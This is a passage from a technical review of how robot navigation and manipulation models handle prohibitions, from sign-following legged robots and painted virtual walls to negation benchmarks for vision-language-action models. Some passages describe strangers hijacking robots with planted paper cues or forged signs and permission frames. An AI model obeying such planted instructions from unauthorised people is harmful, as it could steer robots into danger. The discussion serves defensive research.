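Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, count the opposite behaviour as a success. Their legged robot, ROAM, walks long distances along a planned route. A vision-language model lists what is in the robot's camera images, such as a gravel path, grass or water, and gives each a risk value between 0 and 1. It also marks which surfaces the robot should prefer and which it may step on. A segmentation network finds these things in the image, and the software adds the values to a terrain map. Two networks, trained in simulation, use the map to choose the robot's path and footholds.

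On a university campus in Zurich, the researchers put up a sign warning of road work in 10 metres and prohibiting walking on the path. The vision-language model raised the risk value of the gravel path and marked the grass as preferred, so the robot left its route and walked on the grass. At a second sign announcing the end of the road work, the model reversed the values and the robot returned to the path.

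Two other systems guided the robot along the same course. One, which uses only the shape of the ground, led it straight into the construction site. The other, ViNT, followed a series of goal images recorded on an earlier walk along the course. The images didn't show the construction site, and the robot collided with the barrier, strayed into tall grass several times and never recovered. The goal images left out the prohibition because it didn't exist when they were recorded.

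A sign can also change where the robot puts its feet. Miki and colleagues laid wooden pallets across some grass, and with no sign, the robot walked on both. It kept to the grass when a "DO NOT STEP HERE" sign was on the pallets, and to the pallets when a sign with the same words and a mine warning was on the grass. It also avoided stepping on metal cans beside a sign that described them as explosive.

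All these signs used words, so the experiments don't show whether ROAM would understand a red circle and slash, or one of Qian and colleagues' frames. The vision-language model also turned every "do not" into a number before the instruction reached the networks that move the legs. Because those networks learned how to respond to the map, a high risk value works like an avoidance cost, without the guarantee of a hard constraint.

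A robot can also recognise a prohibition but mark it in the wrong place. During a 10.1 km hike near Zermatt, the vision-language model recognised a fence in front of a construction zone, but the segmentation network failed to mark it correctly in the image. The robot walked into the fence, and a person had to intervene. A person intervened again when the planned route drifted toward another construction area, which the segmentation network couldn't distinguish well enough from the path. The robot walked autonomously for 96.7% of the time. Miki and colleagues report that freely downloadable vision-language models are still worse than the best commercial ones at linking a sign's text to particular objects. Their evidence on signs is thin because they tested each method only once on the campus course.

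### Who may put up a sign

By Qian and colleagues' standard, the road signs in Zurich were unauthorised. The robot followed them even though they conflicted with the route its operators had given it. π0.5 would have failed its test if it had obeyed the STOP note in the same way.

Qian and colleagues want to prevent a stranger from taking over a robot with a piece of paper. In six simulated scenes with hazards such as fire and electric shock, they told MolmoAct2 to follow a cue that specified a dangerous task, and it completed the task in 13.3% of runs. Miki and colleagues instead want to keep a robot from entering a building site when someone planned its route before the work began.

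One way to reconcile them would be for a robot to take tasks only from its user but accept prohibitions from anybody, much as anyone on a factory floor may press an emergency stop. Obeying a false STOP note usually wastes some time, while ignoring a genuine one could seriously injure someone.

People could still abuse signs under this rule. ROAM kept to the pallets when signs closed off the grass, so a person with enough signs could steer a robot wherever they liked. A robot that carries medicine in a hospital can also do harm by stopping. Signs that lift a prohibition need stricter treatment, because a forged notice that road work has ended would send the robot into danger. Qian and colleagues' permission frame has the same problem, since a false frame on a restricted tool would mark it as allowed.

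The robot also has to decide whether a sign is addressed to it. Gross describes a distinction that he and Worth drew between messages, which people interpret by asking what the sender meant, and events that are merely informative, such as a tree bending in the wind. The same conversation can be a message to the people taking part but only evidence to someone who overhears it. Similarly, a STOP sign on a pole is a message to passing robots, but the same sign in a poster or on a T-shirt is not. An image network that recognises the sign in all three places still needs a way to tell them apart.

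### A wall that only the robot sees

If the camera image shows something a robot already avoids, the robot doesn't have to interpret a message. *Seeing the Invisible* (Son and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to heat and radiation, which an ordinary camera can't detect. The software paints a grey wall into the image on the side where the hazard is, and the robot's navigation network steers away from the wall as it would from a real one.

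The network, called OmniNav, follows instructions in words and chooses its movements from camera images. Son and Zhang left it unchanged because adding heat or radiation as a new input would have meant collecting new data and retraining. They also considered showing these quantities directly in the image, but the network might not be able to interpret them, whereas it can already interpret a wall.

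Two thermal cameras cover the area ahead of the robot, and the software divides their view into a left side, two front regions and a right side. It reports a heat hazard on the left if, for half a second, the hottest point on that side is at least 30 degrees hotter than the hottest point in every other region. The same rule applies to the right side.

Radiation is harder to locate, because the detector measures it only at the robot's position. One small network uses recent readings and movements to estimate whether there is a risk. If there is, a second group of networks estimates its direction. They learned from simulated radiation fields with obstacles in 25 layouts. On 14 short recordings from the real robot, the combined method was 85.7% accurate.

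The painted wall then grows inward from the edge of the image over four frames and shrinks again over the next four. In frame k of the growth phase, its length as a share of the image's width is

S × √(k/4)

where S sets the maximum. With S = 0.6, the wall covers 30% of the width in the first frame, then 42%, 52% and 60%, and it disappears by the eighth. Shading makes it look solid, and its lower edge shifts so that it seems to swing into view as the robot turns. The same texture completely covers the view from the side camera facing the hazard. If the sensors find nothing, the software paints nothing and the robot behaves as usual.

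The wall illustrates Worth's argument because it keeps the robot out without using negation. It is a false affirmation, a picture of an obstacle that isn't there. In Worth and Gross's terms, the robot sees only an apparent feature of the room and has no message to interpret.

### How well the painted wall works

Son and Zhang first tested the painting step alone, in two standard sets of simulated navigation tasks. They assumed an invisible hazard at a random point in each run and painted a wall on the hazard's side. The robot steered in the intended direction in 84.9% of runs on the first set and 83.2% on the second. However, painting the walls lowered the rate at which it reached its destination by 6.8 percentage points on the first set and 7.9 on the second.

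A longer wall steers the robot more reliably, but the robot reaches its destination less often. On the first set, it arrived in 68.7% of runs with no wall, 65.4% with S at 0.55, 61.9% at 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.65. Son and Zhang found that steering improved little above 0.6. The robot kept drifting sideways after the wall disappeared. It usually returned to its original heading in successful runs, but tended to keep going the wrong way in failed ones.

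The simulated hazards had no physical extent that a robot could enter, so these steering rates are not violation rates. The tests on a real four-legged robot come closer to measuring safety. They used a heat gun and a room heater as heat hazards and nine bundled uranium rods as the radiation hazard.

| Test | Measure | Without the wall | With the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat gun | Closest distance | 1.06 m | 1.53 m |
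| Room heater | Closest distance | 0.79 m | 1.54 m |
| Uranium rods, exploring | Highest radiation reading | 93 counts per second | 46 counts per second |
| Uranium rods, reaching a goal | Highest radiation reading | 149 counts per second | 137 counts per second |

The radiation readings exclude the natural background. The robot reached its goal in all four tests. In the last one, a box stood between the robot and the rods, so the reading stayed flat and then jumped once the robot passed the box. The wall appeared only after this jump, too late to provide most of its benefit.

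### What the painted wall depends on

The tests didn't cover some gaps in the heat rule. If the hottest point is straight ahead, neither side is hotter than the front regions, so the software paints nothing. It also paints nothing when there are two equally hot heaters, one on each side, because neither is 30 degrees hotter than the other. The wall can only be painted on the left or right, so it can't show the robot that the way ahead is closed.

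Painting over the camera image also removes information. At its largest, the painted wall covers 60% of the front view's width and all of one side view. It could hide a doorway the robot needs, which may explain some of the drop in success. It could also hide a person, whom the robot would then have to detect with other sensors.

The software draws the wall relative to the edge of the image, not at a fixed place in the room, and the wall lasts eight frames, so it isn't a keep-out zone. A zone drawn on a map would still be there if the robot came back an hour later, but this robot's sensors would have to detect the hazard again.

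The method could in principle also convey a person's prohibition. The only input the painting step needs is whether the hazard is on the left or the right. That could come from a user pressing a button or from a marked map, so the user would not have to teach the robot a sign.

But the method works only as well as the navigation network already avoids real obstacles, and in roughly one simulated run in six the robot didn't steer as intended. A planner that scores only the distance to a goal image has no obstacle avoidance for a painted obstacle to trigger. The method may not work well on robot arms either. Without a safety filter, the arm that Tölle and colleagues tested often knocked over obstacles in plain view, so a painted wall in front of the vase would probably have made little difference.

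## Robots told in words what not to do

A robot can't follow a crossed-out picture unless it has learned what the cross means. VLAs have a similar problem with words such as "not" and "never". They take sentences as input, but in recent tests they usually did what they were told not to do. Several research groups have found partial fixes, most of which replace the word "not" with something easier for a robot to use.

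### "Do not put the bowl on the stove"

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (November 2026), Srivastava and Aqlan tested OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, in a simulated kitchen. The robot had learned ten tasks there, all in the same scene, so only the instruction determined which one it should do. They told it in five different phrasings not to do one of the tasks, and checked at every step whether it had reached any of the ten goals.

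| Phrasing | Robot did the forbidden task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 27 of 30 attempts | 90% |
| "do not" | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| "don't" | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| "never" | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| "you must not" | 16 of 20 | 80% |

In total, the robot did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts, or 79%. In the other 25 it stalled and completed nothing. Most of these stalls were probably ordinary failures rather than obedience, because the robot also stalled in 22% of attempts with ordinary instructions. The lower figures for "don't" and "never" are weak evidence that those words work better, since each phrasing had only 20 or 30 attempts.

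A fairer comparison used the same tasks and starting positions with and without the negation. The robot did the task in 81 of 92 attempts when told to and in 76 of 92 when told not to. This difference could be due to chance.

OpenVLA's network registered the word "not", but the word didn't change the robot's goal. Srivastava and Aqlan trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, and in an early layer it perfectly distinguished "not" from a neutral word of the same length. Another classifier estimated which task the robot was pursuing. It gave a task a probability of at least 0.73 whether the instruction was to do it, to please do it or not to do it, but at most 0.05 when the instruction was for a different task.

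The researchers stress that they tested only one VLA in one simulated scene, that the forbidden tasks were harmless, and that none of the ten instructions used to fine-tune the robot contained a negation. Each prohibition also ruled out a whole task, so they did not test limits on how the robot does a task, such as "put the bowl on the stove, but don't touch the vase".

### Holding still

An instruction that contains only a prohibition is unusual because the robot can follow it by doing nothing. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) rarely learn to do that. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that every training example pairs an instruction with a movement, and that some developers delete the moments when the robot is still. In their tests, six robot models started moving in all 200 attempts with an empty instruction. Five of them often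 went on to complete a task that nobody had requested.

Jang and colleagues then added the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. None of the six robots stopped. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before, and a fourth, SmolVLA, fell from a 75.5% success rate on ordinary instructions to 1.0%. Jang and colleagues conclude that the robots treated the sentence as information about which task to do.

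Teaching a robot to hold still helped only partly. The researchers fine-tuned one model on examples in which an empty or meaningless instruction called for no movement. The model completed no tasks when given such instructions, although the robot's arm often drifted. But when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, it completed some other task in 66% to 70% of attempts. It had learned to recognise inputs that don't look like instructions, which would not cover a prohibition such as "do not put the bowl on the stove".

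### "Any food except the chips"

Many prohibitions are part of an instruction to do a task. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) introduces NegaBench, a benchmark for such instructions. In its ten simulated scenarios, a robot might have to pick up the drink that is not red, choose a cup but not the nearest one, or put a tomato somewhere other than in a box. An attempt succeeds only if the robot does the task and respects the exclusion.

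The table gives success rates for three VLAs that had learned the tasks from ordinary instructions. It also gives their rates after adaptation with Li and colleagues' method, NegaAlign, and after conventional training on demonstrations of the negated instructions.

| VLA | Ordinary instructions | Negated instructions | Negated, with NegaAlign | Negated, with extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
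| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% | 57.75% | 68.85% |
| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% | 63.30% | 71.25% |
| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% | 88.45% | 88.60% |

The 2.60% for π0.5 is much worse than guessing. A robot that ignored the whole phrase "that is not red" and picked one of two drinks at random would be right about half the time. In the two scenarios of this type, π0.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, most likely because it ignored only the "not" and went for the red drink.

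### Mapping a prohibition onto permitted actions

NegaAlign requires someone to write out what each negated instruction permits. For example, "Place any food except the chips on the plate" comes with two permitted instructions ("place the fries on the plate" and "place the hamburger on the plate") and one excluded instruction ("place the chips on the plate"). The robot already knows how to do all three, so it needs no new demonstrations.

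During training, the software pairs one camera image with different instructions. The original network processes the image once with a permitted instruction and once with the excluded one. The parts of the image where its responses differ most, such as the fries and the chips, are the ones that matter for the choice. The adapted network then processes the same image with the negated instruction, and training pushes its response in those parts towards the original network's response to the permitted instruction, in this case a request for the fries.

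Li and colleagues make these changes by inserting a few small layers into the network. The layers have 11.6 million parameters, compared with 3.7 billion in all of π0.5. Each layer also has a gate that learns to stay closed for ordinary instructions, so those instructions work as before. Training took 4.6 hours, compared with 180 hours for training on negated demonstrations.

Both the alignment and the gate matter. Without the image alignment, π0.5 followed only 21.35% of the negated instructions. Li and colleagues explain this with an experiment in which they cut connections inside the network. Little changed when the part that generates movements lost direct access to the words, but when the words could no longer influence the image representation, the robot couldn't distinguish a permitted instruction from an excluded one. The words therefore work mainly through that representation. Replacing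 the gated layers with ungated ones left success on negated instructions at 86.65% but cut success on ordinary ones to 40.52%.

On a real robot arm, NegaAlign raised success on negated instructions from 31 of 250 attempts to 222 of 250. On the instruction to put a bowl other than the stainless-steel one into a microwave, success rose from 0 of 50 to 48 of 50. Success with NegaAlign was lowest, at 37 of 50, for "Hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife". When asked directly for the spoon, the adapted robot handed it over in 23 of 25 attempts, so difficulty handing over objects probably doesn't explain all 13 failures. It also still handed over the knife when asked for it, so it hadn't just learned to avoid knives.

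These results are less general than they seem because the robot was adapted to 13 negated instructions that appear to be the same ones used in the test. Li and colleagues describe their aim as adapting a robot to a given set of instructions. The robot may have learned that "not red" means "green" in this scene without learning what "not" means, so a blue drink might confuse it.

Second, most of the prohibitions only restrict which object to pick or where to put it, so the robot can obey them by making the right choice at the start. Two of the real-world tasks require a little more. In one, the robot has to keep meat and vegetables apart on the plates, and in the other, it has to clear a table while leaving a diamond where it is. But no task tests whether the robot would knock over a vase while carrying the permitted drink.

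Li and colleagues also tried having a small vision-language model rewrite each instruction as an ordinary command before it reached π0.5. This gave a success rate of 55.70% on negated instructions and reduced success on ordinary ones to 71.58%. The rewriter sometimes dropped the prohibition, for example turning "Place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate".

### Keeping a hand off the handle

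A prohibition can also apply to one part of an object the robot has to touch. Kim, Kim and Lee (September 2026), in *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, tested this with instructions such as "grasp the mug, but never touch the handle". Their benchmark, NegGrasp, uses a simulated five-fingered hand. They chose forbidden parts that some recorded grasps touched and others clearly avoided, so that a robot ignoring the prohibition would often violate it, but obeying it was always possible. An attempt counts as a violation if any part of the hand comes within 4 mm of the forbidden part.

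The strongest existing system, DextER, violated the prohibition in 57.9% of cases when given the full instruction. Kim and colleagues reduced this to 17.2% with a system trained without examples of negation, which never gives the word "not" to the network that generates the grasp.

Given the instruction "grasp the mug, but never touch the handle", a language model writes a positive instruction such as "grasp the mug" and lists the mug's parts, marking the handle as forbidden. A second network then assigns each point on the mug's surface to one of the listed parts. The points assigned to the handle form the forbidden region.

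The generator starts with 16 random candidate grasps and refines each in 25 steps. A candidate consists of the hand's position, rotation and 22 joint angles, together with up to eight points where the fingers should touch the mug. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which these numbers should change. Kim and colleagues use the velocity to estimate where the contact points will end up:

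estimated final contacts = current contacts + (1 − t) × velocity

Here t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The software can therefore check whether a grasp is heading for the handle long before it is finished, just as a planner can check a world model's predictions.

### Guidance away from the handle

To push a candidate away from the handle, Kim and colleagues adapted a technique from image generation. Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's prediction for the user's description with its prediction for an empty one and exaggerates the difference. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) explains that if a description of something unwanted replaces the empty one, the picture moves away from it. This description is called a negative prompt. *VSF* (2025) gives the formula as

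u = f(p⁻) + λ × (f(p⁺) − f(p⁻))

where f is the network's prediction, p⁺ is the wanted description, p⁻ is the unwanted one and λ is the strength of the guidance. With λ = 1, the negative prompt cancels out and has no effect. With a larger λ, the prediction moves beyond p⁺ in the direction away from p⁻. Someone who wants a street without cars enters "cars" as the negative prompt, and the minus sign in the formula does the work of the word "no".

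The negative prompt for the mug is "Grasp the mug by the handle". Kim and colleagues deliberately phrase it as an ordinary instruction, since that is the only kind the generator understands. The network predicts one velocity for the positive instruction, v(A), and another for the handle grasp, v(B). The software then adjusts the velocity of the contact points:

new velocity = v(A) + w × g

Here w is a weight, set to 4, and g is the component of v(A) − v(B) perpendicular to v(A). The adjustment applies only when the estimated contacts are within 5 cm of the handle.

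A simplified example in two dimensions shows why the right angle matters. Suppose v(A) is (1, 0) and v(B) is (1.2, 0.2), so both grasps move the hand forward and the handle grasp also moves it to one side. Subtracting v(B) from v(A) gives (−0.2, −0.2). Adding four times this difference to v(A) gives (0.2, −0.8), which cancels most of the movement toward the mug. The part of the difference at right angles to v(A) is only (0, −0.2). Adding four times that part to v(A) gives (1, −0.8), so the hand moves aside and still reaches the mug.

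### Pruning the candidates

After steps 10 and 20, the software scores all 16 candidates:

score = ½ × min(a/2, 1) + ½ × (1 − min(b/3, 1))

where a is the distance in centimetres from the estimated contacts to the forbidden region, and b is their distance to the mug. A candidate that touches the mug at least 2 cm from the handle scores 1. One that touches it 1 cm from the handle scores 0.75, and one that touches the handle scores 0.5. A hand that hovers 3 cm from the mug also scores 0.5, so the robot gains nothing by avoiding the handle but failing to grasp the mug.

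The software then draws a new set of 16 candidates from the old set, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(20 × score). A candidate that scores 1 is about 148 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.75. Copies of good candidates replace most of the bad ones.

Copied candidates are a problem because they develop identically from then on. In one test, only 2 to 5 different grasps remained out of 16. Kim and colleagues therefore add a little randomness at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of grasps the same. At the end, the software reconstructs the whole hand for each candidate, discards those too close to the handle and picks the one closest to the mug's surface. If none is far enough from the handle, the software reduces the required distance and may choose the least bad candidate, so the prohibition is not a hard constraint and the robot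 may touch the handle.

### What avoidance costs

The table's last column gives the share of attempts in which the hand avoided the forbidden part and held the object firmly in a physics simulation.

| System | Violation rate | Avoided the part and held the object |
|---|---|---|
| DextER, full instruction | 57.9% | 22.4% |
| DextER, split instruction, best of 16 grasps | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| New generator, split instruction, best of 16 | 19.6% | 38.3% |
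| The same, with guidance | 17.8% | 31.0% |
| The same, with guidance and pruning | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| The same, with guidance, pruning and randomness | 17.2% | 38.7% |

Splitting the instruction and choosing the best of 16 grasps removed almost half of DextER's violations without changing the generator. Replacing the generator removed a third of the remaining violations. Guidance and pruning together lowered the violation rate only from 19.6% to 17.2%. Kim and colleagues found that the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so the reduction from guidance and pruning could be due to chance.

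Guidance alone weakened the grip. Of the grasps that avoided the forbidden part, roughly 48% held the object without guidance and 38% with it. Kim and colleagues explain that guidance pushes the fingers away from the kinds of grasp the network learned. Pruning restored the grip but reduced variety, which brought violations back up to 28.3% until the team added randomness. How much guidance weakens the grip is uncertain, because small changes to other settings moved the last column by up to 12 percentage points.

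Even the full system either touched the forbidden part or failed to hold the object in more than 60% of attempts. All the attempts were in simulation with a single object. The system can handle only one forbidden part at a time, so a robot told to avoid both the handle and the rim would avoid whichever its software listed first.

### Why robots miss the "not"

One explanation is that robots learn almost entirely from positive instructions. Kim and colleagues searched the 49,433 instructions in the dataset behind DextER and found negative words such as "avoid" or "never" in only 23, of which only five prohibited touching part of an object. In all the other instructions, any part mentioned is a place to put the fingers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the network learns to treat every mentioned part this way, so "do not touch the handle" draws the hand to the handle.

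The figures for DextER don't settle whether a robot goes for whatever the instruction mentions, even when told to avoid it. The 57.9% could mean that DextER was drawn to the forbidden part or just that it ignored the clause, since many natural grasps touch that part anyway. The later drop to 29.9% doesn't settle it either, because removing the clause coincided with starting to choose among 16 grasps. The below-chance results on NegaBench are better evidence that robots do this.

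Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, found a related effect when they added clauses with "not" or "don't" about objects irrelevant to the task. π0's success rate fell from 46.5% to 22.2%, and its gripper approached the correct object in 72% of attempts instead of 96%. The clauses didn't change the task, so a robot that either understood or ignored them should have done just as well.

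The other explanation is that the problem comes from the vision-language models that VLAs are built on. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested models such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. On one set of multiple-choice questions, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption described something present, but only 3% of the time when it described something absent. Random guessing would score 25%. CLIP's embeddings for captions with and without "not" overlapped, and larger models did no better.

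This evidence applies only partly to robots. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) separates embedding models such as CLIP from generative models, which write answers to questions. Generative models are closer to what π0 and OpenVLA are built on, and they also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant limitations in 20 vision-language models, with performance first falling and then rising as models got larger. Text-only models can also fail. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit in which open-source language models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation.

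Other results suggest that robots often lose their underlying model's ability to understand negated instructions. Fang and colleagues asked PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, simple questions about the instructions and found that it understood them fairly well before robot training. Kim and colleagues' language model marked at least one forbidden part in all but 6 of 2,843 instructions. But protecting the original model's abilities isn't enough. APT, a robot model designed to do so, followed only 8.2% of the negated instructions in Li and colleagues' tests.

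The lack of negative instructions in robot data is probably the larger cause, because VLAs fail even when the underlying model can interpret the sentence, and because NegaAlign fixed most of the failures without retraining that model. The two explanations also overlap, since Alhamoud and colleagues blame CLIP's weakness on its training captions, which rarely include negation because people describe what is in a picture. When they trained CLIP further on millions of captions with negations, its accuracy on one test rose from 39% to 54%.

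### From "not" to something a picture can show

A similar approach works for matching captions to images. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (November 2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, left CLIP unchanged and removed the negation from its input. For the caption "no toaster", their software lowers the caption's score according to how strongly the image suggests a toaster. Accuracy on one test rose from 24.8% to 82.4%. The method works best when the caption says an object is absent. Looking for a skier doesn't help with "a skier not looking at the camera", because the skier is there either way.

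All these systems rely on software or training data that people wrote to convert the negation into either a permitted alternative or a region to avoid. A user could provide either one without words. For example, instead of asking for any food except the chips, the user could supply a goal image of the hamburger on the plate. The image would be more restrictive than the sentence because it would also rule out the fries.

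The handle of the mug would be even easier to mark visually. Kim and colleagues' pruning and final check use only the points in the forbidden region, so a user could paint over the handle in a camera image, and depth data could convert the paint into points on the mug. Guidance, which contributed little, would still need a description of the unwanted grasp. As with a click on the vase, someone would have to program the software to treat the paint as a warning.

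It is less clear what would replace an instruction such as "don't tilt the cup" or "don't rush", which forbids neither an object nor a region. NegaAlign could perhaps link "don't rush" to "move slowly" if the robot had already learned to move slowly on request. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested such an instruction.
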